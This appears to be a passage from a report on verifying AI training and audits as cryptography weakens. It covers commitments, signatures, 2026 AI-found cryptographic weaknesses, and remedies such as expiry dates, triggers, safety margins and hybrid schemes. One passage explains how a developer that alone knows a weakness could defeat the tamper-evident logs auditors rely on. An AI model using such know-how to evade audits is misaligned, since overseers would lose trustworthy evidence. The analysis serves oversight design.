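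|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Given two points *G* and *H* on a curve, find the number *k* for which *H = kG* | Standard choices for sumcheck-based systems, which include most provers for large models |
| Hash functions | Find two different files with the same fingerprint | An alternative that avoids elliptic curves and probably withstands quantum computers |
| Lattices | Given a table of numbers *A* and a list *b = As + e*, find the secret list *s*, where *e* consists of small random errors | An emerging alternative |

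With elliptic curves, the developer commits to the weights *w₁* to *wₙ* by calculating

*C = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ*

where the *G*s are fixed public points on the curve. The sum is itself a single point, so the commitment stays short however many weights there are. For a well-chosen curve with 256-bit numbers, the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps. If someone found a much faster one, a developer might be able to commit to one data set and later pass off another as the original.

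Signatures have the same weakness. A developer's signed training record and a chip's attestation are good evidence only while nobody else can work out the private key.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks that were found using the model Claude Mythos Preview and did not affect any system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key.

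In November, Anthropic released results about lattices. They matter because the main American standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on structured lattices, in which the numbers follow a pattern that makes the system more efficient. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed the work. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the most prominent result is a quantum attack whose computing requirements grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible.

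For a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the computation required grows roughly like *n^(log n)*. Cryptographers had expected something closer to *2^n*. In the simplest form of each formula, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises *2^n* from 2^256 to 2^512, but raises *n^(log₂ n)* only from 2^64 to 2^81.

These formulas leave out constants, which are enormous in this case. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The new attack currently needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from practical. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured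 lattices.

NIST (2026), the American standards agency, assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic, however, is somewhat less confident than before in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

A separate and potentially more serious announcement followed on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing models it had not released, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. These flaws lie in the mathematics of the methods, not in a particular program. The companies say that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no algorithms and are withholding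 their methods. The statement does not imply that anyone can break a proof of training.

Officials have revealed little more. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a statement by three American government bodies that the discoveries affect some systems now in use but do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The inference is based mainly on a list of methods that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to look for. The list includes the common 256-bit curves and pairing-based cryptography, but not RSA, an older system based on multiplying large primes, or some larger curves.

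If Valsorda is right, many current proofs about large models would need to be rechecked, because they use elliptic curves with numbers about 256 bits long. But the NSA presented its list as examples of methods it does not approve for those systems, so a method could be listed without having a new weakness. For now, a verifier has reason to avoid 256-bit curves in a new system, but no good reason to reject an old proof as false.

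### What happens to old proofs and records

A confirmed break would not make every old proof worthless. The weakness would have existed all along, so a proof's value depends on who knew about the weakness and when. If a verifier received a proof in 2026, and the developer could not have exploited the weakness at that time, the proof is still good evidence. A proof that the developer first shows anyone in 2029 is much weaker, whatever date it carries.

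The verifier therefore needs its own evidence of when it received each proof. It could keep a copy, or fingerprint its old records again with a stronger method and have an independent body date the result. It has to do one of these before the original method fails. A verifier with a complete copy of the training record from 2026 is in the best position, because it does not need a fingerprint to tell whether the developer has changed the record since.

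It is harder to assume that a developer didn't know about a weakness when it is a leading AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses using models that outsiders could not use, so the companies under inspection were among the first to know. Both told the American government, but a verification system should not depend on every company doing so, especially in an agreement between rival states. Brundage and colleagues intend their highest assurance level to let auditors rule out significant deception by a developer, but a weakness known only to that developer could undermine the tamper-evident logs used in such an audit.

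Upgrading encryption later cannot restore the secrecy of data that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later. If a developer sent an auditor its training logs over an encrypted connection, someone who copied the traffic could read the logs once the encryption was broken. Developers who worry about trade secrets therefore have another reason to want auditors to work on company premises.

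Programming mistakes are a more ordinary danger. Researchers have found proof systems whose constraints left out a necessary condition, so some false statements would pass. Finding such a mistake casts doubt on every proof made with that version of the system, even if the underlying mathematics is sound.

### Keeping conclusions up to date

Regulators can limit the damage in several ways, each of which works against only some of these failures:

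| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Gradual change that nobody has noticed, such as steady gains from better prompts | Anything that happens before the date |
| Stated validity conditions | Changes in assumptions that the auditor wrote down | Assumptions that nobody thought to mention |
| Retesting trigger | Public events, such as the release of a powerful new tool | Discoveries that their finders keep secret |
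| Safety margin | Improvements smaller than the margin | Sudden large improvements |
| Replaceable cryptography | Known weaknesses, in future proofs and signatures | Secrets that someone has already copied, and all problems outside cryptography |

An expiry date is the easiest to apply, because the regulator does not have to notice that anything has changed. Suppose that discoveries serious enough to overturn a test result arrive at random, once every two years on average. If results last a year, the chance that one fails before it expires is

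*1 − e^(−1/2) ≈ 39%*

and the regulator would then go on relying on it for about six months. If results last three months, the chance falls to 12% and the delay to about six weeks. At $300,000 for a limited audit, testing four times a year would cost $1.2 million per model, so a regulator might want to repeat only the most important tests that often.

Experts can set the expiry date for a cryptographic method too late. In October 2026, NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), its final timetable for replacing older cryptography. The timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Six weeks after NIST approved it, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the change immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had expected their own transition to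 take several years, now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state their assumptions, and they want each audit to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For a capability test, the auditor might write that the result applies to one exact set of weights, with the listed tools and up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task. If the developer later let customers use a million tokens, the result would lapse, and no one would first have to show that the change mattered.

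They also call for new reviews after major changes, such as new releases and serious incidents. A release trigger would miss the failures described here, because the model stays the same while methods improve elsewhere. A regulator would also need triggers based on outside events, which might include a large jump in an unchanged model's test scores, a successful low-communication run at ten times the previous scale, or a warning from a standards agency. Someone also has to be responsible for watching for these events.

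The December findings show how such a trigger can fail. An auditor might have accepted a proof on the condition that nobody knew of a weakness in the cryptography behind it. After the joint statement, the auditor still could not tell whether this condition held, because the companies had not said which algorithms were weak. They had good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them could have helped attackers. A regulator could get around this by having a trusted government agency privately tell auditors which proofs to stop accepting. That would be much harder between rival governments, since one might know about a weakness in an algorithm that the other still relied on.

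Safety margins can keep evidence valid for longer when methods improve gradually. An evaluator who expects later techniques to be worth up to a 20-fold increase in training compute could test a model about that much stronger for the same ability. If the stronger model also fails with the best current tools, the older model's failure is more convincing. But a stronger model may not exist yet, and the margin is only as reliable as the estimate of future progress. Limits on communication have the same weakness. If a limit makes hidden training a thousand times slower, and better methods then cut the communication needed a hundredfold, hidden training might be only ten times slower.

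Cryptographers use larger keys as a safety margin, and CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. Larger keys work well when the computation needed for an attack grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They work much less well against attacks like the new one on lattices, because doubling *n* multiplies the simplified estimate of that computation by only 2^17, instead of 2^256.

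CIRG therefore also recommends systems in which operators can quickly replace one scheme with another, and hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. If two schemes each had a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and the risks were independent, the chance of both failing in that period would be 0.25%. The real figure is probably higher, since the same AI systems can look for weaknesses in both. A hybrid signature takes little extra computation, but one complete proof of a training run already takes far too much, and a second would roughly double it.

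A developer could replace the cryptography in a proof system without redesigning the whole system, because the commitment scheme is largely independent of the rest. For example, the developer could keep sumcheck and switch from elliptic curves to hash functions. Producing the new proofs would still take a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to about 270 million numbers and produce the related proof. If the time grew in proportion, 500 billion weights would take about ten days on one such processor. The switch would protect only new proofs. To replace an old one, the developer would have to prove the training again from its stored records.

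Hardware is harder to change. Otto notes that systems bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years, and the NSA advises planning for equipment that nobody can update. Chips designed for verification may take six to ten years to reach regulators, so their designers should assume that today's signature methods will need replacing. Making chips that can accept a new method after they leave the factory would solve this problem, but the governments relying on them would have to agree on who may approve the update.
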